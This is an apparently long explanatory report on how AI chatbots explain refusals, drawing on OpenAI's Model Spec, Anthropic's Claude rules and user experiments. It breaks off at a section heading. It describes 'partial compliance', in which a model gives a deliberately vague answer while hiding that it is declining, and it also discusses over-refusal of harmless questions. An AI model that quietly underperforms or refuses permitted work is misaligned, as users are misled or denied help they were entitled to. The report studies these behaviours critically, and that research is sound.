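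The psychologist Daniel Wegner showed that trying to suppress a thought can also backfire. In 1987 he and his colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students rang it repeatedly, and when the researchers then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more than students who hadn't had to suppress it first. Nobody has told the man with the party to forget anything, so his case is milder, but he may find the comparison hard to put aside when he next sees his friend.

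*How Not to Fall for the White Bear* (2019) applies this research to habits. A student who resolves not to open Facebook when the computer starts may become more likely to open it, and would do better to plan to open the word processor instead. Offering the man a lion costume follows the same advice, because it gives him something else to think about without mentioning the comparison.

Bringing an idea to mind for a moment is different from strengthening it. Psychologists have tested whether repeatedly rejecting a stereotype weakens it. In 2000, Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues showed people photographs of skinheads paired with words. Participants pressed "no" if the word fitted the stereotype, as "criminal" did, and "yes" if it didn't. After 480 trials, a test of automatic reactions no longer detected the stereotype. But participants had practised both rejecting the stereotype and affirming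 its opposite, so it was unclear which had helped.

In each of two experiments in *When "Just Say No" is not enough* (Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues, 2008), some participants practised at length rejecting information that fitted a stereotype, while others practised affirming information that contradicted it. The first experiment then measured automatic stereotyping, and the second measured automatic liking or disliking. Affirming the contradictory information reduced these reactions, while rejecting the stereotype made them stronger.

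That result has not held up in every study. *Just say no! (and mean it)* compared two ways of rejecting information that fitted a racial prejudice. Participants who answered "No" showed no significant change in automatic prejudice. Those who answered "That's wrong" became less prejudiced on the test, and a second study found the benefit mainly in people who were already motivated to control their prejudice. This wasn't an exact repeat of Gawronski's experiments, but it suggests that a denial can help if it expresses a judgement that the information is wrong.

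These scores are also hard to interpret. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (2021) explains that a person's score can improve because they get better at noticing or correcting a biased response, even if the underlying association hasn't changed. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Malleability of Automatic Gender Stereotypes*, Lenton, Bruder and Sedikides (2009) combined studies of several methods of changing these stereotypes, including suppression, and found a small overall effect.

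Participants in the training experiments responded many times, whereas a refusal is one sentence, so the experiments are weak evidence that a single explanation makes a user more prejudiced. The evidence better supports a narrower worry, that a model can't count on a denial to undo the effect of raising the subject. If the model has to mention the comparison, calling it a racist falsehood may work better than merely ruling it out. But the firmer wording also sounds more like a reproach, and the man may already be wondering what the model thinks of him.

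### The trouble with the polite excuse

The obvious remedy is to give, as people do, a reason that nobody could help and that has nothing to do with the person asking, but people often make these reasons up. Fang and Zhao cite earlier research in which Arabic speakers favoured "white lie" reasons. The students in their own study were writing about imaginary situations, so they could invent their reasons. One student, in a group aged 18 to 21, told the boss that his wife had been ill and he needed to look after her. Answers like this show what people think will be acceptable, but not how often they lie.

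If its developer requires honesty, a model can't use a sick wife as an excuse, because it doesn't have one. It can still say it is unable to help when that is true. For the woman with the phone, the fact that the model can't tell who owns it is a good excuse, provided that this is the actual obstacle. One way to check is to ask whether the model would still refuse if the obstacle disappeared. If she offers a death certificate and proof that she inherited the phone, and the model accepts them but still declines because a rule forbids all unlocking instructions, then its first explanation was true but misleading.

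People often push back on excuses, at least in plays. In the comedies from 1720 to 1760 that Reichl studied, about three-quarters of first refusals led to at least one more attempt at persuasion, and a fifth led to five or more. Playwrights have their own reasons for prolonging a quarrel, but a chatbot user can try again with almost no effort, so a pretext may not work for long.

Vague excuses are honest, but they don't work well for chatbots either. The 63 students who gave a reason in every situation offered 79 of their 89 vague reasons to teachers and bosses. "I'm busy" works because everybody is busy sometimes and the listener can imagine the rest. A chatbot that answers within seconds can't use that excuse, so a user who gets a vague reason from it can imagine fewer innocent explanations.

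The costume request is harder than the phone request because the model can draw monkeys and has all the information it needs. "I'd rather not use a monkey for this one, but a lion would suit the theme" is honest and kind, and doesn't mention the comparison. But it presents the refusal as the model's own choice, the sort of reason Weiner found most likely to annoy people. Citing a rule would avoid that, if the developer really has one that covers the picture, but the man might then ask what it is.

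## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to say

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish descriptions of how their models should behave, including how to refuse a request. Both companies once told their models to give hardly any reasons for refusing, because reasons sounded preachy. OpenAI later asked for a brief reason in most cases, while Anthropic left the choice to the model.

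### OpenAI's one-sentence refusals

In the first edition of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models to keep refusals to a sentence and never to be preachy. In one example, a user asks for a list of racist jokes, and the model should reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." In the reply given as wrong, the model says it can't "in good conscience condone racism", adds that it is important to treat everyone with kindness, and suggests celebrating diversity instead.

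According to the same passage, the model should acknowledge that a request may have nuances it doesn't understand. "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't include this acknowledgement, and it would be hard to fit both the acknowledgement and the refusal into one short sentence.

OpenAI sometimes wanted the model to do more than refuse. When a user asks for a news article behind a paywall, the model says it can't bypass paywalls and asks what information they were looking for. When another user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and credit card numbers of everyone at a company called Acme, OpenAI marks a bare refusal as wrong. It prefers a reply that declines to give private information but lists the company's well-known employees with their public contact details.

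Bare refusals were the right answer to requests for things as different as help growing a dangerous pathogen and the lyrics of a song. Saying little about the pathogen might keep a dangerous reader from learning something. But copyright isn't secret, and a user who knew it was the obstacle could have gone to a lyrics site.

A brief refusal doesn't always keep much from a user with bad intentions. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first edition, a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting is told "I can't help with that", while a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for gets an answer. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's answer, and the thief wouldn't need the refusal explained to work out how to reword the request.

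In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a comment from OpenAI that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule without guessing at the user's intent or making them feel bad. But OpenAI had found that citing a rule could sound "preachy, accusatory, or condescending", so it was training its models to say "can't" with minimal details, though it was "not thrilled with this". The comment fits the research on how listeners find accusations in irrelevant remarks, but it describes OpenAI's experience and gives no figures.

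Mowshowitz thought leaving out the details was worse than giving them. A user who gets no details can't tell how to fix the request, and the lack of detail "is itself infuriating". OpenAI had marked "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as the wrong reply to a request for a graphic sex scene, but Mowshowitz preferred it because it gave the user some idea of the problem. For the racist jokes, Mowshowitz would have accepted "Sorry, that would violate my code of conduct". This refusal is still vague, but the user learns that the model is following a rule and isn't simply unable to write jokes.

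### A brief reason and some help

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described some requests as needing "refusal or extra caution". By October, it had changed this phrase to "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the new refusal style to 12 September 2025, and OpenAI expected it to make replies "more helpful and transparent". The model should now typically explain briefly why it can't answer fully, then give as much safe help as it can. OpenAI applied this to its models from GPT-5 onwards and expected older ones to keep giving short, neutral refusals.

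Several requests appear in both the 2024 and the October 2025 editions, with different right answers.

| Request | Right reply, May 2024 | Right reply, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Racist jokes | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Declines, says it doesn't write content that insults people over race or ethnicity, and supplies other jokes |
| An erotic story set on a train | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "I can't create sexually explicit content", then a milder story |
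| The full text of a children's book | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Declines to give the full text and offers a summary or a list of characters |

The new reply about racist jokes gives a reason, but OpenAI still marks the reply that lectures the user about kindness as wrong. Both replies mention race, but the right one describes what the model does and doesn't write, while the wrong one tells the user how to treat people, which would be relevant only if the user needed to be told.

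Giving the reason is also safe because this user explicitly asked for racism, unlike the man planning the party, who overlooked the offensive part of his request. OpenAI's examples under this rule don't include a request like that man's.

OpenAI says that when a user explicitly states an illicit purpose, the model should refuse without explaining why, with something like "Sorry, I can't help with [X]". In its example, a user says they are building a spherical bomb and asks for the bomb's volume so they can buy enough explosives. The model declines to calculate quantities for explosives. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without mentioning a plan to build one, the model calculates it and adds a safety note.

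The formula for the volume of a sphere is in any school textbook, so this refusal doesn't protect any information. OpenAI has the model refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the crime. Explaining this would do little harm but also achieve little, since a user who has just told the model about a bomb can guess why it declined. The model may still add neutral facts about the law and the likely consequences, as long as it doesn't shame the user for asking.

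OpenAI also forbids the model to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it shouldn't reply, "Do you intend to actually build the bomb?" The rule spares innocent users an insulting question, and guilty users would probably lie anyway. But it also prevents the model from asking the woman with her father's phone why she wants to get into it, when her answer might have shown whether to help her.

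Some of OpenAI's own examples seem to conflict with the rule about illicit purposes. One user openly asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. The reply OpenAI recommends gives a reason for refusing and outlines how such pamphlets work, for instance by promising belonging and pushing for quick action. OpenAI presents the outline as a way to help communities protect themselves, and most of it is common knowledge, but a recruiter could use it too. Another user enjoys taunting a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. The model replies that it can't write taunts about someone's identity and offers to think of jokes that don't put anyone down.

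A user who writes only "I want to shoot someone" should get a reply that suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional. OpenAI grades a bare refusal as "minor issues", between right and wrong. The refusal does no damage here, but it misses a chance to calm the user down.

OpenAI's style rules allow few of the usual polite phrases in a refusal. People often soften a refusal by expressing regret, but OpenAI bans "I regret to inform you" and "unfortunately I can't" because it counts them as the model commenting on itself. "Sorry" is allowed, and many of the correct replies begin with it.

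OpenAI's rule on how to refuse is a *guideline*, the lowest level of authority in the document. A user, or a company that builds on the model, can override a guideline without saying so, for example through the tone of a conversation. The ban on helping with crimes is at the highest level, and nobody outside OpenAI can lift it. A company could therefore have the model explain its refusals at length or hardly at all, but could not have it help with the bomb.

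### The editions since October 2025

The December 2025 edition added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI says the model should decline to take part in dangerous activities or help conceal harm, but should also offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and at least its title addresses the old ambiguity of "can't".

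The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, in the hope that models would use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, adds that OpenAI changed some defaults and retired "most detailed style guidance". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that most style rules were removed.

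The 2025 refusal rule was part of that style guidance, between a rule against condescension and one about formatting, so its exact wording is best treated as OpenAI's position in late 2025. The position has probably not changed much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

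### When a company wants its instructions kept secret

Many people use these models through another company's service, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, and don't see the instructions that company has written for the model. If the model refuses a request because of one of those instructions, the company may not want it to explain why. A vague refusal then protects the company, whereas in the earlier cases it protected the user or a stranger.

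OpenAI worked through such a case in 2024, using a chatbot for a company called Acme. Acme tells the chatbot that it may not give refunds and that customers can get them only from a person in the store. Acme also tells it to express sympathy and make sure customers feel heard if they complain and ask for a refund. The chatbot may share the first instruction but not the second, and it must not quote or paraphrase the message that contains them.

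A customer asks the model to reveal Acme's secret message. The right reply is "I can't do that. Can I help you with something else?" In the wrong reply, the model declines to disclose Acme's instructions "verbatim or in a paraphrased form". Both replies are truthful refusals, but the wrong one ends with words copied from the message, so it reveals part of what the model is refusing to disclose. It also confirms that the message exists and that Acme wants it hidden.

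The customer then asks whether the chatbot is allowed to give refunds. It should answer that it isn't, and that a person in the store has to approve them. The wrong reply gives the same information but adds that the chatbot is there to make the customer "feel heard". That phrase reveals the second part of the instructions and probably makes the chatbot's sympathy less comforting, because it now obviously comes from a script.

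The case shows that a model can keep an instruction secret and still tell the customer what they need to know, which here lets them go to the store. OpenAI's general rule in 2024 was that the model should share anything the company had not marked as private, but should not reproduce the instructions in full or in a form that lets someone reconstruct them. OpenAI thought companies might want secrecy because they regard their instructions as intellectual property or would find them embarrassing. Embarrassment is a weak reason to keep a customer uninformed. OpenAI promised further guidance on which instructions a model should reject.

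OpenAI sometimes accepts a reply that disguises the reason for a refusal. In an example it kept from 2024 to October 2025, a recipe app has told the model to discuss only food, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The approved reply begins "My area of expertise is culinary recipes and advice" and offers cooking tips. It doesn't mention the instruction or say that the model is declining, which Mowshowitz found odd. "Expertise" also suggests that the model knows nothing about sport, when the app has told it to avoid the subject. This does little harm in a recipe app, where users don't expect sports news, but the same approach would be misleading in a general chatbot.

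By October 2025, OpenAI had a separate rule on *privileged information*, its term for content such as a company's private instructions. A model that can't carry out an instruction should say so, within the limits of that rule. OpenAI also promised that people using its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, would be able to see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't require it, so someone refused by a shop's chatbot may have less claim to an explanation than someone refused by ChatGPT.

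### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic publishes the *system prompts* for its Claude apps, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation begins. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 told Claude not to say why it was declining a request or what the request could lead to, because doing so comes across as preachy and annoying. It told Claude to offer an alternative if it had one, and otherwise to keep its reply to one or two sentences.

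Anthropic's prompt went further than OpenAI's 2024 rule. It barred the model from saying "what it could lead to", which is the feared consequence and the detail that makes a refusal specific. Anthropic's stated concern was tone, but a model that followed the prompt would also have avoided pointing out a dangerous step or explaining a racist comparison.

Anthropic was gentler in its November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. It asked Claude to keep a conversational tone when it was unable or unwilling to help, and to avoid bullet points in refusals, because extra care can make a refusal easier to take.

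On 22 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and reserves firm rules for especially serious cases. When Claude declines a request, it must be open about not helping, but it may withhold its reasons if it judges that prudent. It must not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to have done its best.

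A company that builds on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This is close to what the user on OpenAI's forum asked for. The company can also tell Claude to keep its instructions confidential, but Claude should not deny that it has any.

Anthropic suggests that Claude decide how to respond by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. This method can apply to explaining a refusal as well as to deciding whether to help.

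### How the two sets of rules compare

OpenAI's 2025 rule has the model briefly explain a refusal by default and leave out the reason only in exceptional cases. Anthropic requires Claude to say that it is declining but makes giving a reason optional. The difference may matter little in most conversations, but a model that follows OpenAI's rule may give a harmful reason out of habit, while Claude may leave out a useful one because it wrongly judges that to be safer.

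OpenAI is more willing to let its model refuse without saying so. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the answer OpenAI recommends is that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. This doesn't answer the question, and the model doesn't admit that. OpenAI's reason is that the user may just be tinkering with the model, or may be a parent with a child listening. The reply is kind to the child, but an adult who wanted a straight answer would have to notice that the model had avoided the question.

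OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie, and Anthropic tells Claude to avoid even white lies, so neither company's model should claim that its image tool is broken to spare someone's feelings. The companies also agree about tone. Both concluded from experience that moral explanations annoy people. They first cut explanations in general, then allowed them again in a milder form.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's rules more easily because it publishes examples of right and wrong replies. In its account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people couldn't debate what a model should decline, and the model would decide. But OpenAI also acknowledges that the public text omits some internal policy distinctions and usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. A user who compares a refusal with the published rules therefore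 can't be sure whether the model made a mistake, followed an unpublished distinction or had not yet been trained on the latest edition.

Users can check whether Claude told them it was declining, but it is much harder for them to check whether it was right to withhold the reason. Anthropic leaves that decision to Claude's judgment of what is prudent, and users see only the result.

OpenAI's rule also depends on judgement, because the model has to decide whether a user's purpose is explicit, which help is safe, and how much detail belongs in a brief reason. For the costume request, the model could say "I can't make images that could demean someone" or explain in a sentence that racists compare Black people to monkeys. Both reasons are brief, and OpenAI's rule permits either one, followed by the offer of a lion. Claude could also offer the lion and say only that it won't draw the monkey costume.

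## Experiments on how people react to refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back on explanations because they thought users found them preachy. In experiments, however, people have mostly preferred refusals with an explanation to refusals without one. This may not contradict the companies' view, because few experiments have tested the moralising explanations they wanted to get rid of.

### Four styles of refusal

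*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of four styles of refusal. The baseline was a brief refusal with no reason. The others were factual, opinionated and diverting, the last of which steers the user towards something else. One of its two studies covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests its policies ruled out.

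Participants rated the brief refusal significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. This is good evidence that people dislike bare refusals, but it doesn't show that the lack of a reason is why. A bare refusal is also shorter and gives the user nothing to do next. Participants may have liked the diverting style because it gave them an alternative.

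### A reason compared with no reason

Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 480 American participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant used four chatbots and rated two replies from each. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The experiment produced 3,840 rated pairs of question and reply.

All the questions looked harmless, and the researchers told participants what motive to imagine for asking them. For "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?", some participants imagined that they were rescuing a relative's family photos and messages, like the woman with her father's phone, while others imagined that they wanted to expose someone's private conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance from the question alone, so they were based on no more information about the person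 asking than a real chatbot would have.

Some participants got full answers when their motive was innocent and refusals when it was malicious, and the rest got the reverse. Everyone saw each type of refusal once. After each reply, they filled in a set of seven-point scales. The table shows how much each type of refusal changed the ratings compared with a full answer.

| Type of refusal | What the chatbot did | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Disturbance |
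|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Declined in a few words, such as "I can't answer that." | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
| Explained | Declined and gave a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Redirection | Declined and offered related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information without saying that it was leaving anything out | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

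Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by about three-quarters of a point, raised perceived transparency by about one and a half points, and lowered frustration by about half a point. The measure closest to insult was disturbance, for which participants reported whether they felt "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed" by how the chatbot had handled the request. Explained refusals scored 0.38 points lower on it than direct ones. So a typical reason hurt people slightly less than no reason, perhaps because people who get no reason imagine an unflattering one.

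A minority may have felt insulted even though the average disturbance rating fell by 0.38 points. The average would fall by the same amount if explanations lowered the rating by 0.7 points for nine people in ten and raised it by 2.5 points for the tenth. A developer who cares about the woman with the phone would want to know whether some people reacted that way.

The researchers also didn't control how specific or accusatory the reasons were. They told GPT-4o to word every reply differently, and their sample explanation was that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". That reason is vague, and someone asking about a relative's phone might well take it personally. The experiment therefore compares giving a reason with giving none, and doesn't show whether a specific reason works better than a broad one.

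The results are harder to apply to real refusals because the questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which hardly any model would decline to answer. Some of the frustration was probably about being refused at all. A thoughtful person might hesitate over a man's request for a picture of his friend in a monkey costume, so the man may be readier to accept a refusal, or more easily hurt by the reason for it.

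### Why partial compliance did well

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on every scale. It seems to suit a model that can't tell who is asking, because a curious person gets a general answer, a criminal doesn't get the details, and neither is accused of anything.

But many participants may not have realised that they had been refused. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and such replies could not say that the chatbot was declining. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, they scored partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. They also rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only type of refusal that hid the fact that the chatbot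 was declining. Nobody told participants what was missing, so they could judge only how open a reply seemed.

These replies come close to the disguised weak answers that Anthropic forbids. OpenAI's safe completions normally state that something is missing and briefly explain why, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test replies like that. Participants might have liked them nearly as much, or the admission might have lowered their ratings towards those for redirection.

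Hiding that an answer is incomplete can also be dangerous. One of the questions was what to do about a wild animal in a suburban area. Someone who mistakes a deliberately vague answer for a complete one has no reason to look for better advice before going outside.

### How much the user's motive mattered

The motives participants pretended to have hardly affected their ratings overall. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants thought the reply was, while motive accounted for about 0.04%. Participants pretending to have bad intentions also liked full answers and tended to consider them appropriate.

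Motive affected how people took a refusal, especially a partial one. When the motive was innocent, participants found partial compliance only 0.76 points less satisfying than a full answer, and no more disturbing. When the motive was malicious, the drop in satisfaction was about two points. This makes sense if a general answer is enough for most innocent purposes but not for a particular scheme. For example, an overview of how companies prevent network intrusions can teach a curious person a good deal without providing the specifics needed to break into a network.

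Explained refusals scored higher on satisfaction than direct ones by nearly the same margin whether the user's motive was innocent (0.78 points) or malicious (0.74 points). Developers therefore can't assume that only people with good intentions appreciate an explanation.

Zheng and colleagues advise working on refusals rather than on detecting intent, but they also found that accurate detection would add substantial value. Both conclusions rest on role-play, and the researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character. A person told to imagine planning an identity theft loses nothing when the chatbot declines to help, and probably doesn't feel caught out when it explains why.

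### What models and reward models preferred

Zheng and colleagues collected replies from nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find out whether models refused in the way participants liked. They used 45 harmless-looking questions that GPT-4o had generated for the project and 440 questions that look harmful but can be innocent in context, taken from an existing test set, CASE-Bench. Each model answered every question three times, once with no motive given, once with an innocent motive and once with a malicious one. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into the five types.

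The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, while Claude tended to redirect. When the researchers added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking question, models that had answered in full often switched to some form of refusal, but seldom to partial compliance. These patterns describe models from around early 2025, because newer models have replaced all nine and OpenAI adopted safe completion partly to move away from flat refusals.

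The researchers also had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score all five types of reply. Developers use reward models' scores to train other models. Partial compliance often got the lowest score of the refusals. When the motive was malicious, several models gave their highest score to direct refusal, the type that participants liked least, but two ranked full compliance first on the harmful-looking questions whatever the motive.

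Zheng and colleagues think these scores partly explain why models so rarely use partial compliance. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on the scores. The low scores aren't necessarily a mistake. A reward model that gives low scores to evasive answers will also give them to partial compliance in the form the researchers used, and most users would presumably want evasive answers scored low if they could see what was missing.

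### When explanations come too often

People who use a chatbot every day may see the same explanation many times. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations still help when refusals are common. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and geography, and asked them to rate the replies. Some replies were correct, and an equal number were deliberately false.

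One group saw no refusals. In the other groups, either two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, with or without a reason. The refusal without a reason was "I'm unable to answer that question." The version with a reason added either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they were more frequent, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. More frequent refusals lowered satisfaction only when they came with a reason. Participants who saw four bare refusals were no less satisfied with each one than participants who saw two.

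Participants may have tired of refusals in general or only of repeated excuses, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Those who saw two refusals with reasons saw each reason once, while those who saw four saw each reason twice. "I found conflicting information" sounds like a comment on the question the first time, but it may sound like a stock phrase the second time. If repetition was the problem, a model could avoid it by giving reasons specific to each request.

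At the end of the session, participants who had seen explained refusals did have a less negative view of refusals by AI systems, and the number of refusals made no clear difference to this. But neither explanations nor refusals changed what participants thought of the chatbot as a whole. A developer who measured only overall opinion might conclude that how a model refuses makes no difference, even though users gave most refusals close to the lowest possible score.

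Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their *need for cognitive closure*, which is how much they like definite answers and dislike uncertainty. Participants with an average or high need were more satisfied, on average across all the replies they received, if their group got explanations, but those with a low need were not. However, Nahar and colleagues didn't find that this trait changed how much a reason increased satisfaction with the refusals themselves.

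The reasons in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. They reflected on the chatbot rather than the person asking, so nobody had cause to feel accused, and they couldn't have raised an offensive association or pointed a criminal to a dangerous detail. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of giving a harmless reason, which was about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale for an occasional refusal and perhaps nothing for frequent ones. If a reason carries some risk, that risk has to be weighed against this benefit.

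The reasons were also invented. The researchers assigned them to questions, so "I found conflicting information" didn't describe anything the model had done. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their satisfaction rose. High satisfaction therefore doesn't show that a reason is true.

People's preference for a reply doesn't show that the reply is good for them. In every group that saw refusals, participants preferred a false answer to a refusal, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences could learn to guess at answers when it should decline. A model trained to make its refusals as satisfying as possible could similarly learn to give whatever reasons people like.

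### Writers who were told they were lazy

The chatbot was polite in most of these experiments, but Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) included deliberately rude refusals in *Beyond Compliance*. They wanted to know whether a chatbot that sometimes refused harmless requests could make creative writers think about how much they relied on AI. They interviewed 22 writers aged 20 to 33, usually for two or three hours each.

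Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. A chatbot built on GPT-4o first answered the requests normally, then refused them in five tones: standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and criticising. Every refusal included an opinion about why asking an AI for this was inappropriate, a factual claim about what an AI lacks, and three things the writer could do instead.

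One writer asked for outlines to connect two paragraphs of a story. In the standard refusal, the objection was to the way of working: it was inappropriate to have an AI create complex outlines because this "diminishes the creative process". The criticising refusal was directed at the writer and began, "No. I'm not here to spoon-feed your narrative laziness".

Writers' reactions depended on what they wanted the chatbot to be. Those who thought of it as a tool heard even the standard opinion as "scolding", and preferred the factual explanations because they seemed more objective or humble. Those who wanted a sympathetic collaborator found the accusation of laziness too personal, but some thought the opinion about good writing practice was "caring". A few liked being provoked. One compared it to having someone question their ability, which made them want to "take up the challenge".

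One writer felt reproached by a sentence that another found kind, which makes it hard to find a wording that offends nobody. But the writers agreed that a refusal should give both a reason and an alternative, as long as the content fitted their own ideas about writing.

Sometimes the chatbot asked about the writer's motivation before it refused. Some writers found that the question helped them reflect, and it could also seem courteous. Another said they might not have a motivation they could put into words. These reactions suggest that people can welcome a question about their methods, but they provide little evidence about questions meant to find out whether the user is planning a crime, which OpenAI forbids its models to ask.

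The interviews can't show how common each reaction was. The researchers warned the writers that the chatbot would refuse and might be offensive, which probably made the refusals less upsetting. The writers had also just watched the chatbot do what it now said it couldn't do, so they had more reason than most users to treat the refusals as an exercise. And calling a novelist lazy is much less serious than hinting that she is a racist or a thief.

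### Tact and harshness in robots

Researchers who study robots have come closest to a controlled test of tactful and harsh refusals. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams on robots that object to unethical commands. People thought less of a robot when the harshness of its response didn't match the seriousness of what the person had done. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) cites the same work and adds that the mismatch made the robot less likeable.

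If this result carries over to chatbots, no single tone would suit every refusal. "I won't help you degrade your friend" would be far too harsh for the man planning a party, who has at worst been careless. A cheerful offer of a lion costume might strike anyone who sees it as too mild a reply to someone who wants the same picture as a racist joke. But a chatbot often can't tell how serious the offence is, because that depends on what the user has in mind. It can match its tone to the offence only when the request makes the intent plain, as when a user asks outright for racist jokes.

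Leaving out the moral reason may also do harm. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* deals with robots that ask a follow-up question when they receive an ambiguous command that may be immoral. Under earlier methods, the question could mislead people about the robot's moral intentions and weaken their belief that the act was wrong. The revised questions avoided both problems in the experiment. A chatbot that declines without mentioning the moral objection might leave a similar impression, though a clear refusal doesn't suggest that the chatbot would comply.

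Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to read short scenes and rate robots' replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as trust, empathy and blame. In one scene, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot might answer, "I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others", or say that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. Participants rated constructive refusals, like the offer of a dolly, as most trustworthy and worried ones as most empathic.

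Both replies give a tactful reason and neither blames the supervisor, so the comparison shows which kind of tact people prefer. Kuzmenko and Shvai also report that, in a computer simulation of robots working with people, explained refusals helped to sustain trust. However, the researchers had fitted the rules for the simulated people's trust to the ratings from the written scenes, so the simulation shows what those ratings would imply over many interactions and isn't separate evidence that explanations work.

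None of these experiments had a chatbot refuse the same safety-related request with a tactful reason for some users and an accusatory one for others. Such a test wouldn't be difficult. Users locked out of a phone could read either "I can't check whose phone this is, so I don't give unlocking steps to anyone" or "I don't help people get into phones that aren't theirs". The two reasons are about equally long and specific, so a difference in how hurt people felt would probably be due to the accusation. A third group could get a refusal with no reason, which would show what developers most need to know, whether an accusatory reason is worse than none.

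### Harms and benefits that ratings miss

Unlike Qin and colleagues' writers, participants in the chatbot studies by Nahar and Zheng rated replies to questions that the researchers had chosen. They didn't need the answers themselves, so they were probably calmer about refusals than real users are. They were also probably less likely to feel accused, because an insult aimed at an assigned character doesn't hurt the participant much. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two replies, do write their own prompts.

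The same studies also ended each exchange as soon as the participant had read the reply. Much of the value of an explanation comes later, when the user corrects a misunderstanding, types in the name from a blurry photo of a pill bottle or finds a different tool. Participants could not do any of this, so the ratings may underestimate the value of a good explanation. To measure that value, experimenters would have to let participants continue and count how many got what they legitimately needed.

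The ratings are also a poor guide to whether a reply creates offensive associations. A participant can be satisfied with a reply that has just put a demeaning comparison into his head. Zheng and colleagues included questions about jokes, memes and song lyrics, but they asked how participants reacted to the chatbot, not what the reply had brought to mind. An experimenter could show people the costume refusal with and without the racist comparison, give them an unrelated task, and then ask what the picture would have suggested to them. The study would need Black participants, both as users and as the friend who sees the reply, because their reactions might differ a great deal from those of the man who typed the request.

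Uplift is even further from what these studies measured. If an explanation named the one step that makes a long procedure dangerous, ordinary participants would probably sincerely rate it as transparent and helpful, since they don't intend to use it. Participants pretending to be malicious might rate it even higher. Satisfaction can therefore rise as the explanation becomes more dangerous. To detect the danger, researchers would have to give people with relevant skills a safe stand-in for the harmful task, show some of them the explanation and others a bare refusal, and compare how far each group got.

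## Ratings, moderation records and interviews from real use

Outside the laboratory, people make their own requests and have more to lose from a refusal. Some vote on the replies they get, some keep posting after a moderator removes their work, and a few have told interviewers how a refusal felt.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

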